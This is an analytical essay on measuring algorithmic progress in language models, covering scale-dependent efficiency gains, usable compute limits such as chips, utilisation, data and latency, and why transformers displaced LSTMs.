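When efficiency gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with the larger compute budget typical of its year, but with no new inventions during the series. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so the growth rate in that comparison is zero.

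Byrnes gives a simpler example. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 compute budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. If developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then only scale it up, a study that measures progress against the LSTM will record a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or 39 per cent a year, even though the algorithms have not changed.

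Whether a regression like the one by Ho and colleagues makes this mistake depends on its data. In this example, a small transformer from 2025 would be no better than an equally small one from 2018, so with enough such models in the data, the regression would find no progress after 2018. But collections of published results contain few small models from recent years, and the formula that Ho and colleagues used has the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so it can represent a change of slope only as progress over time.

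Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the two effects by holding compute fixed. Using the earlier figures, it estimates a total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 of 21,400-fold if budgets grow as they did, and 155-fold if every run stays at 10^18 FLOPs. With compute fixed, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so progress after its adoption would be much slower still.

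The starting point also explains much of the gap between Ho and colleagues' threefold yearly gain and the 1.24-fold gain that Patel and Han found for model recipes. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and gave every recipe its best balance of parameters and tokens. Their comparison therefore excludes the gains from adopting the transformer and from balancing parameters and tokens better, which dominate the longer history.

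Gains can also shrink as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that strict selection of training text helps at small compute budgets, helps less at larger ones, and eventually does harm. This fits Patel and Han's suspicion about their own gain from data.

### Multi-query attention

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, drew a similar distinction before Gundlach and colleagues did. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or not at all at a low compute budget but a lot at a high one, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. They classify the transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 20 to 50 times, using the training compute published with the first transformers for translation. The upper figure comes from a comparison with an ensemble, a group of networks whose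 combined predictions take several times as much compute to produce. The range is still not far from the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017 using a different task and a different baseline.

They then tested several changes on two small versions of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
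|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of token order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues interpret the first two rows as support for their scheme because both changes hurt the smaller model more. But neither change improves on the baseline at either size. The supposedly compute-independent changes lose much of their benefit in the larger model, where their combined gain falls by half. Two model sizes, a little over a factor of two apart, are also too few to establish a trend.

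The gain of 0.96 for the larger model with sparse attention also looks wrong. That model reached a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542. Under Sanderson and colleagues' definition, a method that gets below the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1. The same problem affects multi-query attention, which finished slightly below the baseline.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) calls multi-query attention a great example of a compute-dependent innovation. In ordinary attention, several units called heads work in parallel. Each head computes a key and a value for every token, and compares the current token with the keys of earlier ones to decide how much of each value to use. When a trained model generates text, it keeps all these keys and values in memory and reads them again for every new token. In multi-query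 attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the stored data by a factor equal to the number of heads.

Multi-query attention makes a trained model generate text faster but barely speeds up training. In Noam Shazeer's original 2019 tests, training time per token fell from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds, while decoding time per token fell twelvefold, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Predictions became slightly worse. Developers adopted the method for its faster decoding, which an experiment measuring training loss per FLOP cannot detect.

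Researchers could also foresee the advantage of multi-query attention without a large training run, because the memory it saves can be calculated from a model's dimensions. A model with GPT-3's dimensions has 96 layers, 96 heads per layer and lists of 12,288 numbers for each token. It stores two of these lists per layer, or 2 × 96 × 12,288 numbers per token, which take up 4.7 megabytes at two bytes each. A passage of 2,048 tokens fills almost 10 gigabytes, and multi-query attention reduces this to about 0.1 gigabytes. The saving becomes more important as models and passages grow.

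This matters for Josephson's broader claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A gain can grow with scale and still be visible, or at least predictable, in a small experiment. By Sanderson and colleagues' own figures, the larger of the original transformers took only 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. Tom Davidson raises a similar objection, and Josephson replies that the experiments leading companies now consider small would have been very large a few years ago. The Chinchilla correction supports Josephson's claim better than multi-query attention does, because the small experiments before Chinchilla had suggested the wrong conclusion.

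### How far the curves can be trusted

The evidence for a steeper transformer curve comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues' runs, which used far less compute than the training budgets of 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that an earlier version of their work used experiments below 10^18 FLOPs, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, to draw conclusions about 10^23. The slopes might change between those scales.

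The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The largest LSTM in the latest version has 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so by the 6ND formula it took about 10^17 FLOPs. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs close to 10^18 FLOPs to reach a loss of 4.4, so the 29-fold gain is already outside the measured range. To match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOPs, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run.

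Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes. They held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. The total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the constants a and a′ fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though this also changed the predicted losses in the range where they have measurements. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these cases, so that conclusion is much firmer than the figure of 3,360.

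The tuning of the LSTM is a more serious concern than the statistical error of the exponents, which is at most 0.001. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers, and almost no one has done the same for large LSTMs. For example, the LSTM recipe that Gundlach and colleagues started from used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. When they turned dropout off, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the transformer's entire advantage at a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered settings could narrow the gap or change the slope.

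Other choices may also have held the LSTM back at larger sizes. It always had one layer, whereas the transformers became deeper as they grew. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results, but only at these small sizes. In training, the LSTM's gradient reached back over 32 tokens, while the transformer could use a whole passage of 128. About 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters are in the vocabulary table, which leaves little over a million for the recurrent network. A curve measured on such models may be a poor guide to an LSTM whose parameters are mostly in the network. On the other hand, passages of 128 tokens are very short, and a transformer's ability to look up any earlier token should help more in longer ones.

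Scale-dependent gains also cannot explain all recent progress, because they require growing compute budgets. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data and improvements to later stages of training are more plausible causes of that progress.

Still, there is good evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale to some degree. The Chinchilla correction follows from a scaling law fitted to much larger models, and the LSTM's disadvantage widened within the range of the experiments. The size of the transformer's gain at modern budgets is much less certain. It is close to Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000, but this adds little support because they regard that figure as a naive extrapolation too.

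### Two curves that both assume a run

A gain that depends on scale is still a gain in compute efficiency. However, f(C) compares two training runs as if a developer could carry out both. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need more than 10^30 FLOPs to match a transformer trained with GPT-4's compute, far more than anyone has used. Transformers are also much faster on parallel chips because they can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, and f(C) doesn't include this advantage.

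A method that raises usable compute makes larger training runs possible, even if it is no more efficient than the old method at scales where both work. For example, if the old method fails at 10^23 FLOPs and the new one does not, developers can now train at that scale. Extending the old method's scaling curve past the point where it fails would make this look like an efficiency gain.

Several of the newer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including a simpler form of normalisation and different learning-rate schedules, saved few FLOPs but made training more stable and reliable. Patel and Han likewise found only a modest efficiency gain from six years of changes to model recipes. The transformers that Gundlach and colleagues compared had scaling curves with almost the same slope, so steeper curves do not reconcile that modest gain with a large contribution from model research.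 Unless the slopes diverge at larger budgets, the value of the later changes must lie mostly in something that a comparison per FLOP does not measure.

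## Usable compute and what limits it

As models, passages, clusters and training times grow, gradients explode or vanish, chips run out of memory, and the links between chips become too slow. Patel and Han think much of model research has consisted of removing such obstacles so that developers could use far more compute, a contribution that their own efficiency figures leave out. They argue for this but do not measure it. Their largest runs took 10^19 FLOPs, which a single H100 can perform in about seven hours, and few of these obstacles appear in runs that small. The only sign of trouble in their experiment, mentioned in a footnote, is that their version of the GPT-3 recipe had gradient spikes on the Pile.

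### Earlier versions of the claim

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a related conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, Go or speech into their programs, which helped only at first. General methods based on search and learning kept improving as computers became faster, and eventually outperformed those programs. Sutton therefore recommends methods that "continue to scale with increased computation". The essay compares whole approaches and contains no measurements, so it cannot show whether a particular change to the transformer made more compute usable.

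*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea may succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. This fit is one reason some methods can use so much compute. Most components of deep neural networks existed by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that these networks require. The networks became practical only after researchers repurposed graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

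Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on accelerators, which chip designers have optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips favouring transformers make it harder for other kinds of model to compete. Sutton treats scaling with computation as the mark of a good method, but Hooker's cases suggest that how well a method scales also depends on the chips.

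In 2024, Ho and colleagues came close to Patel and Han's claim. They estimated that the transformer has a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7, but said this could understate its value if the transformer also helps developers to "productively channel compute". In that case, the transformer would be responsible for part of the millionfold growth in physical compute, which their regression attributes entirely to scaling.

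Gundlach and colleagues list several advances that their comparison per FLOP leaves out. FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOPs, and methods for splitting a model over many chips make large runs more feasible. Another example comes from their experiments, in which they trained transformers with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves all parameters at the same rate, and with AdamW, which adapts the rate to each parameter. AdamW was only 1.67 times as efficient as SGD, and the two scaling curves had almost the same slope. But they found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD and a batch size above 128. Large runs divide each batch among thousands of chips, so a limit on the batch size also limits the number of chips that can share the work. The figure of 1.67 does not account for this limit, though better settings might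 remove it.

### Two conditions

Usable compute is the largest compute budget that a developer can use in an acceptable time on the available chips, with the last FLOPs of the run still lowering the loss. A budget is too large if the model does not fit into memory, if training would take 20 years, or if the calculation breaks down halfway. It is also too large if the run finishes but the extra computation does not lower the loss, for example because the model had already learned all it could from the training text.

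The second condition usually fails gradually. A larger batch gives a more precise gradient, but beyond a certain point more precision is of little use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximate formula for the fall in loss from a single step:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit/b).

Here b is the batch size in tokens, ΔL_max is the fall in loss from one step with an infinitely large batch, and b_crit is the critical batch size. When b equals b_crit, a step lowers the loss by half of ΔL_max. Doubling the batch from there doubles the compute per step but reduces the loss by only a third more. Any estimate of usable compute therefore depends on how small a return on extra compute still counts as useful.

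Usable compute also depends on money. A company that buys twice as many chips can often train with twice the compute, without any new research. Measuring a method's contribution would require comparing the largest useful run with and without it, using the same chips and deadline. Patel and Han do not make this comparison, and the history of training compute cannot substitute for it, because developers bought more chips and improved their methods at the same time.

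### The factors of a training run

The formula for training compute given earlier needs one more factor for real runs:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration × productive share.

The productive share is the fraction of a run's duration spent making lasting progress. The rest goes to failures, restarts and repeated steps.

Meta's LLaMA 65B, from 2023, shows how the factors combine. Meta trained it on 2,048 A100s, the predecessors of the H100. Each chip processed about 380 tokens per second, so 1.4 trillion tokens took just under 21 days. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates a utilisation of 49.5 per cent from these figures. Multiplying the number of chips, peak speed per chip, training time and utilisation gives 5.7 × 10^23 FLOPs. The 6ND formula gives 5.5 × 10^23, slightly less because it leaves out attention.

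Llama 3 405B followed in 2024. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a utilisation of 41 per cent on about 16,000 H100s and a productive share of training time above 90 per cent. Meta used 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, half its 8-bit peak. At these values, training would take about 73 days.

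| Factor | LLaMA 65B | Llama 3 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 | 16,384 | 8.0 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 3.2 |
| Utilisation | 49.5% | 41% | 0.83 |
| Duration | 21 days | 73 days | 3.5 |
| Productive share | 100% (assumed) | 90% | 0.9 |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 5.7 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 67 |

The 67-fold increase came from more chips, faster chips and a longer run. Utilisation and the productive share both fell, although Meta kept utilisation at 41 per cent with eight times as many chips, each three times as fast and therefore harder to keep supplied with data. The table does not show how low utilisation would have been with the software of 2018, so it does not measure how much engineering contributed.

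### The ceiling behind each factor

Epoch AI estimated how fast three of the factors have grown in the largest training runs since 2018. It also roughly estimated utilisation, using data from only 22 models.

| Factor | Growth per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.69 | Money, chip supply, electricity, and the difficulty of dividing one run among many chips |
| Peak speed | 1.41 | Chip design and the precision of the numbers |
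| Utilisation | about 1.1 | Movement of data within and between chips |
| Duration | 1.53 | The advantage of waiting for better chips and methods |
| Productive share | no estimate | Hardware failures and unstable training |

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Chip supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI accelerators, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But a training run can only use chips that can work together on the same model. Epoch AI found that growth in frontier training compute slowed beyond about 10^22 FLOPs, and suggests that larger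 runs needed big dedicated clusters and better hardware, though it is not confident in this explanation.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports utilisation of 56 per cent of peak on a small cluster of 128 H100s. Even a chip that only multiplies large matrices reaches only about 80 per cent. ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2 per cent on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), so a large cluster need not be much worse than a small one. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, notes that the utilisation of large runs has barely changed over time, and concludes that better systems software has made training about 2 times as efficient, rather than up to 20 times. That is a fair objection to a claim about efficiency. But at Epoch AI's growth rate, the number of chips in a large run increases almost 40-fold in seven years, and keeping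 utilisation steady over such an increase is a large gain in usable compute.

Utilisation may not stay steady as training runs grow. In a theoretical model of three-month runs on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that it begins to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, 40 times the compute of Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that size in late 2027. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the critical batch size grows much faster with compute, as one set of experiments suggests, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^33 FLOPs.

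A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at an exponential rate of g per year, a run of d years has an effective compute proportional to d × e^(-gd), which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best duration is 8.6 months. Faster efficiency gains lower this limit on useful training time, so if algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best duration would be less than five months.

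Meta lost 56 per cent of OPT-175B's training time to failures, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). ByteDance later kept 97 per cent of training time productive over three months on 9,600 GPUs. At that rate, the chips that trained OPT-175B would have done more than twice as much useful work in the same time.

The formula leaves out memory because a model that does not fit in memory produces no useful FLOPs at any speed. Instability can reduce the productive share or end a run altogether. The formula includes FLOPs that do not lower the loss, so the critical batch size and the supply of data are separate limits.

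### Training text as a ceiling

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. A much larger run would have needed many more labelled photographs, and therefore more human work. Next-token prediction removed this limit because the label for each passage is the token that follows it. One person giving one label per second would need about 500,000 years to label as many examples as Llama 3 405B learned from.

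After that, the amount of text limited usable compute. Under the Chinchilla correction, a balanced run uses roughly 20 training tokens (D) per parameter (N). Substituting N = D/20 into the compute formula C = 6ND gives C = 0.3D², so the compute of the largest balanced run grows with the square of the number of tokens.

| Text | Tokens | Largest balanced run in one pass (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 9 billion | 2.4 × 10^19 |
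| Training text of Llama 3 405B | 15.6 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| All public human-written text (estimate) | 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 |

The last estimate, published in 2024 by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, has a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. In practice the text runs out at a lower compute budget, because developers often train a smaller model on more tokens to make it cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for only 2.7 × 10^27 FLOPs.

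The table also shows that the 12-fold gain Patel and Han measured for data reflects the quality of the newer text and almost none of the benefit of having more of it. A balanced run of 10^19 FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough for their experiment. GPT-3, by contrast, used 13,000 times as much compute as OpenWebText can support in one pass. Quality and quantity can conflict, since a filter that keeps only the best tenth of a corpus reduces the compute of the largest balanced run by a factor of 100.

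Developers can also train on the same text several times. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the value of repeated text. If a corpus has U different tokens and the model sees each of them k times, the result is about as good as training once on

D_eff = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 - e^(-(k-1)/15.4))]

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, so there is little loss. Forty passes are worth only 15 times the original text, although they cost as much compute as 40 times as many fresh tokens. However often the developer repeats the text, it is never worth more than 16.4 times its original size. Repetition thus raises the data ceiling considerably, but does not remove it.

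### Three ways to change a scaling curve

Suppose an old method follows the illustrative curve from earlier up to 10^23 FLOPs, the most compute it can use. A new method could shift the curve (a scale-invariant gain), make it steeper (a scale-dependent gain), or extend it to the right without changing the rest. In the table, the shifted curve has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. The steeper curve has an exponent of 0.17 instead of 0.15 and meets the old curve at 10^19 FLOPs.

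| Method | Loss at 10^21 FLOPs | Loss at 10^23 FLOPs | Loss at 10^25 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.34 | 2.02 | not possible |
| Shifted | 2.22 | 1.96 | not possible |
| Steeper | 2.28 | 1.97 | not possible |
| Extended | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.86 |

The extended curve has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1 up to 10^23 FLOPs, so it brings no benefit in that range. But a developer with 100 times that much compute would get the best model from the extended curve. A method that stopped at 10^23 FLOPs would need a compute-equivalent gain of 100 to do as well. Experiments below 10^23 FLOPs cannot distinguish the extended curve from the old one, so Patel and Han's small runs cannot confirm their explanation.

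### Sorting an innovation

Many inventions change the curve in more than one way. Four questions help to separate the effects:

1. At a budget where both methods work, does the new one reach the same loss with fewer FLOPs? If so, it improves compute efficiency.
2. Does the saving grow or shrink when both budgets increase? Answering this takes measurements at several scales.
3. With the same chips and the same deadline, is there a budget at which only the new method works or keeps improving? If so, it raises usable compute.
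4. Could the old method have passed that ceiling with a cheaper fix, such as better settings? If so, the new method deserves less of the credit.

The fourth question is often the hardest, because few researchers spend time and compute on rescuing a method that everyone else has abandoned.

| Change | Fewer FLOPs for the same loss? | Larger useful runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filtering of web text | Yes, in small runs | No, it leaves less text |
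| Text from the whole web instead of pages recommended on Reddit | Not because of its size | Yes |
| Chinchilla correction | Yes, in large runs | No, it increases the need for text |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Yes, 1.67-fold | Probably, through larger batches |
| Splitting a model over several chips | No | Yes, if the model is too large for one chip |

### Is an impossible run just an infinite gain?

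One could object that usable compute is not a separate idea, because if the old method can never reach the new method's loss, the new method has an infinite compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues write in an appendix that when a method stops improving at some level, the gain may be undefined beyond that level, which informally means that the old method would need infinite compute.

But an infinite gain carries very little information. Suppose one invention doubles the largest possible run and another increases it a thousandfold. Both have a gain of 1 below the old ceiling and an infinite gain just above it, although the second is far more valuable. Nobody can average infinite gains into a yearly rate or multiply them with other gains. The ratio of the new ceiling to the old one, 2 for the first invention and 1,000 for the second, measures how much each raised the limit.

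Calling the compute-equivalent gain "infinite" also does not explain why a method failed to reach the target. If the method has stopped improving, no number of FLOPs would be enough. If it only needs more memory than the chips have, it might reach the target with a modest number of FLOPs on better hardware, so the gain could be finite and even small.

Other fields have the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues cite a review of linear programming, a standard technique for planning and scheduling. According to the review, better algorithms made solvers 9 times as fast between about 2001 and 2020, and 50 times as fast for problems that also involve whole numbers. But the most significant advance was that solvers could handle many problems they couldn't solve before.

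### Does only the cost matter?

A second objection is that a developer cares only about the price of a given level of performance. Slow links waste chip time and a shortage of memory forces the developer to use more chips, so both raise that price. A ceiling on usable compute would then be just a region where training becomes expensive, and a single dollar figure could cover both efficiency and usable compute.

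Many limits on usable compute make faster training more expensive but not impossible. When the links between chips are the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. To train ten times as fast, a developer would then need 20 to 30 times as many chips. An invention that removes the bottleneck would reduce that cost.

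Latency, the minimum delay before a calculation or a message is complete, limits training speed however many chips are used, because a model's layers have to run one after another, and so do the training steps. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, each of the L layers needs at least four matrix multiplications in sequence per step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If each multiplication takes at least t_L seconds, training on D tokens in batches of b tokens takes at least 4 × L × t_L × D/b seconds. With 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens, a delay of 9 microseconds and a limit of three months, the largest balanced model has about 430 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10^31 FLOPs to train. Going beyond that would require a shorter delay, a longer run, larger useful batches or fewer layers, since adding chips would not help.

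No developer is close to this limit, and money would run out first. At September 2024 rental prices, 10^30 FLOPs would have cost more than a trillion dollars. So far, then, many limits have probably raised costs steeply rather than stopped developers outright. A dollar estimate is still incomplete unless it specifies a deadline and what money can buy. For example, developers cannot buy another collection of existing text like the web, though they can pay people to write more text or generate it with other models.

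## From recurrent networks to transformers

Until 2017, most language models and translation systems were recurrent neural networks such as the LSTM. The transformer replaced them within a few years. It runs much faster on parallel chips, which raises usable compute. It also reached a lower loss per FLOP than the LSTMs of the time, which is a gain in compute efficiency. Newer recurrent networks that also train in parallel make it possible to distinguish these two advantages, which people often merge.

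### Why a recurrent network reads in order

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each token to the next:

h_t = g(h_(t-1), x_t).

A recurrent network calculates each state h_t from the previous state h_{t-1} and x_t, the list of numbers for token t, using the same function g at every step. A chip therefore needs h_1 to calculate h_2, and h_2 to calculate h_3. A passage of 2,048 tokens takes 2,048 steps in a row, and a second chip cannot start in the middle. The backward pass goes through the same steps in reverse.

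The LSTM also has a cell state c, which it updates by

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the new candidate c̃_t to add. This update is simple, but both gates and the candidate depend on h_(t-1) as well as on x_t. The chip cannot calculate the gates for token 100 until it has finished token 99.

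Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Each layer of their transformer multiplies every token's list by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, these give the output

softmax(QK^T / √d_k) V.

The product QK^T contains a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives a weighted average of the values. Dividing the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the dimension of each key, keeps them from growing so large that the gradients almost vanish. In a language model, a mask removes the scores for later tokens so that a prediction cannot depend on the token being predicted.

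Within a layer, no token's output depends on another token's output, and the whole training passage is available from the start, so the chip can calculate the predictions for all 2,048 positions at once. The layers still have to run one after another. A trained transformer still generates text one token at a time, because each new token is part of the input for the next.

Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a passage of n tokens and lists of d numbers, leaving out constant factors.

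| Layer | Operations | Sequential steps | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Attention | n² × d | 1 | 1 |

A self-attention layer takes fewer operations than a recurrent layer when the number of tokens in the sequence, n, is smaller than the dimension of the vectors that represent them, d. This was usually true of the single sentences that translation systems processed. In passages long enough for n to exceed d, self-attention takes more operations.

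### The same arithmetic on a parallel chip

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s on large matrix multiplications but needs at least 10 microseconds for any operation. An LSTM layer has eight d × d weight matrices, four for the token and four for the hidden state, so it takes 16d² FLOPs per token. An attention layer has four such matrices, which take 8d² FLOPs per token, and computing the scores and weighted averages over a sequence of n tokens adds 4nd per token. If d is 1,024 and n is 2,048, each layer takes about 34 billion FLOPs to process the sequence.

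The attention layer needs five successive operations (four matrix multiplications and the softmax) and finishes in about 53 microseconds. The LSTM layer can multiply all the tokens by its four input matrices in advance, but it must still compute the hidden state in 2,048 successive steps. Each step requires 8 million FLOPs, which the chip could perform in 8 nanoseconds at full speed, but the step actually takes 10 microseconds. The LSTM layer therefore needs 20.5 milliseconds in total, almost 400 times as long as the attention layer, and its utilisation is below 0.2 per cent.

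| Tokens | LSTM, billion FLOPs | LSTM, milliseconds | Attention, billion FLOPs | Attention, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 9 | 5.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 2,048 | 34 | 20.5 | 34 | 0.05 |
| 8,192 | 137 | 82 | 344 | 0.35 |
| 32,768 | 550 | 328 | 4,670 | 4.7 |

At 32,768 tokens, attention takes more than eight times the FLOPs of a recurrent layer but runs 70 times faster. On this chip, attention would be slower only above about 2.4 million tokens.

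Developers can use more of the chip by running many passages through the LSTM in parallel, because each step then becomes a larger multiplication. But it would take almost 1,200 passages, or 2.4 million tokens, to fill the 10 microseconds with arithmetic. If the largest useful batch is 4 million tokens, the layer can keep fewer than two chips fully busy, and every further chip lowers utilisation. Wider networks do more arithmetic in each step, so the delay lowers utilisation less. But their weights may not fit in the chip's fast internal memory, in which case the chip has to fetch them again for every token.

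The LSTM's problem is thus a ceiling on usable compute.

### Training costs in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested their transformers on translation. The strongest recurrent system in their comparison was GNMT, Google's translation system, which used LSTMs. The comparison also included ConvS2S, a convolutional system that combines neighbouring words and, like a transformer, processes all positions of a training sentence at once. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human reference translations, and higher scores are better.

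| System | English–German BLEU | Training cost | English–French BLEU | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Transformer, 65 million parameters | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, 213 million parameters | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

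The smaller transformer trained in 12 hours and the larger one in three and a half days, both on one machine with eight P100 chips. On English–German translation, the smaller model beat GNMT with a seventh of the training compute. On English–French, which had eight times as many sentence pairs, the smaller model scored below GNMT, but the larger one beat even the GNMT ensemble with about a fiftieth of the compute. However, the paper gives the larger model's English–French score as 41.0 in one place and 41.8 in others.

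The training compute figures are given in FLOPs but measure chip time. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of chips and by an estimate of the speed each chip could sustain, so the figures include time the chips spent waiting. The larger transformer's run used much less arithmetic than its figure suggests. Each batch had about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens, and each token passes through roughly half of the parameters. Over 300,000 steps, the 6ND formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, which is less than half of the figure in the table and close to Epoch AI's estimate of 7.4 × 10^18. The comparison with GNMT therefore does not separate better use of the chips from lower loss per FLOP.

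ConvS2S provides limited evidence that parallel training alone did not guarantee the transformer's results. It also trained in parallel, yet the smaller transformer beat it on English–German with about a third of the training compute. ConvS2S outperformed GNMT on English–German with less compute, but had no compute advantage on English–French. Attention alone did not guarantee the transformer's results either, since GNMT already combined attention with LSTMs. Most systems that used attention before 2017 also relied on recurrence, and the transformer's novelty was to do without it.

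### Tokens late in a passage

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on loss per FLOP. It compares LSTMs and transformers trained on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers by parameter count, excluding the vocabulary table, rather than by compute. The two measures are closely related here because both networks use two FLOPs per parameter per token in the forward pass. By the paper's count, attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to a transformer's compute, where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the network's width, or 8 per cent when both are 1,024. If both kinds of network trained on the same number of tokens,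 the LSTM's deficit was mostly a higher loss for the same number of FLOPs and had little to do with speed.

The likely cause is that an LSTM's state has a fixed size, and information from the first token has to survive up to a thousand updates to help predict the last one. A transformer can look up the first token directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used 128-token passages, so it may understate the transformer's advantage.

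### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

None of this shows that recurrence itself was a dead end, because some recurrences do not have to run in order. Consider a linear one,

v_t = a_t × v_(t-1) + b_t,

in which a_t and b_t depend only on the token. Two steps in a row give

v_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × v_0 + (a_2 × b_1 + b_2),

which is again one multiplication and one addition. A chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps everywhere in the passage at once, then merge the merged steps, and so on. This method is called a parallel scan. It takes 11 rounds for 2,048 tokens, since 2^11 = 2,048.

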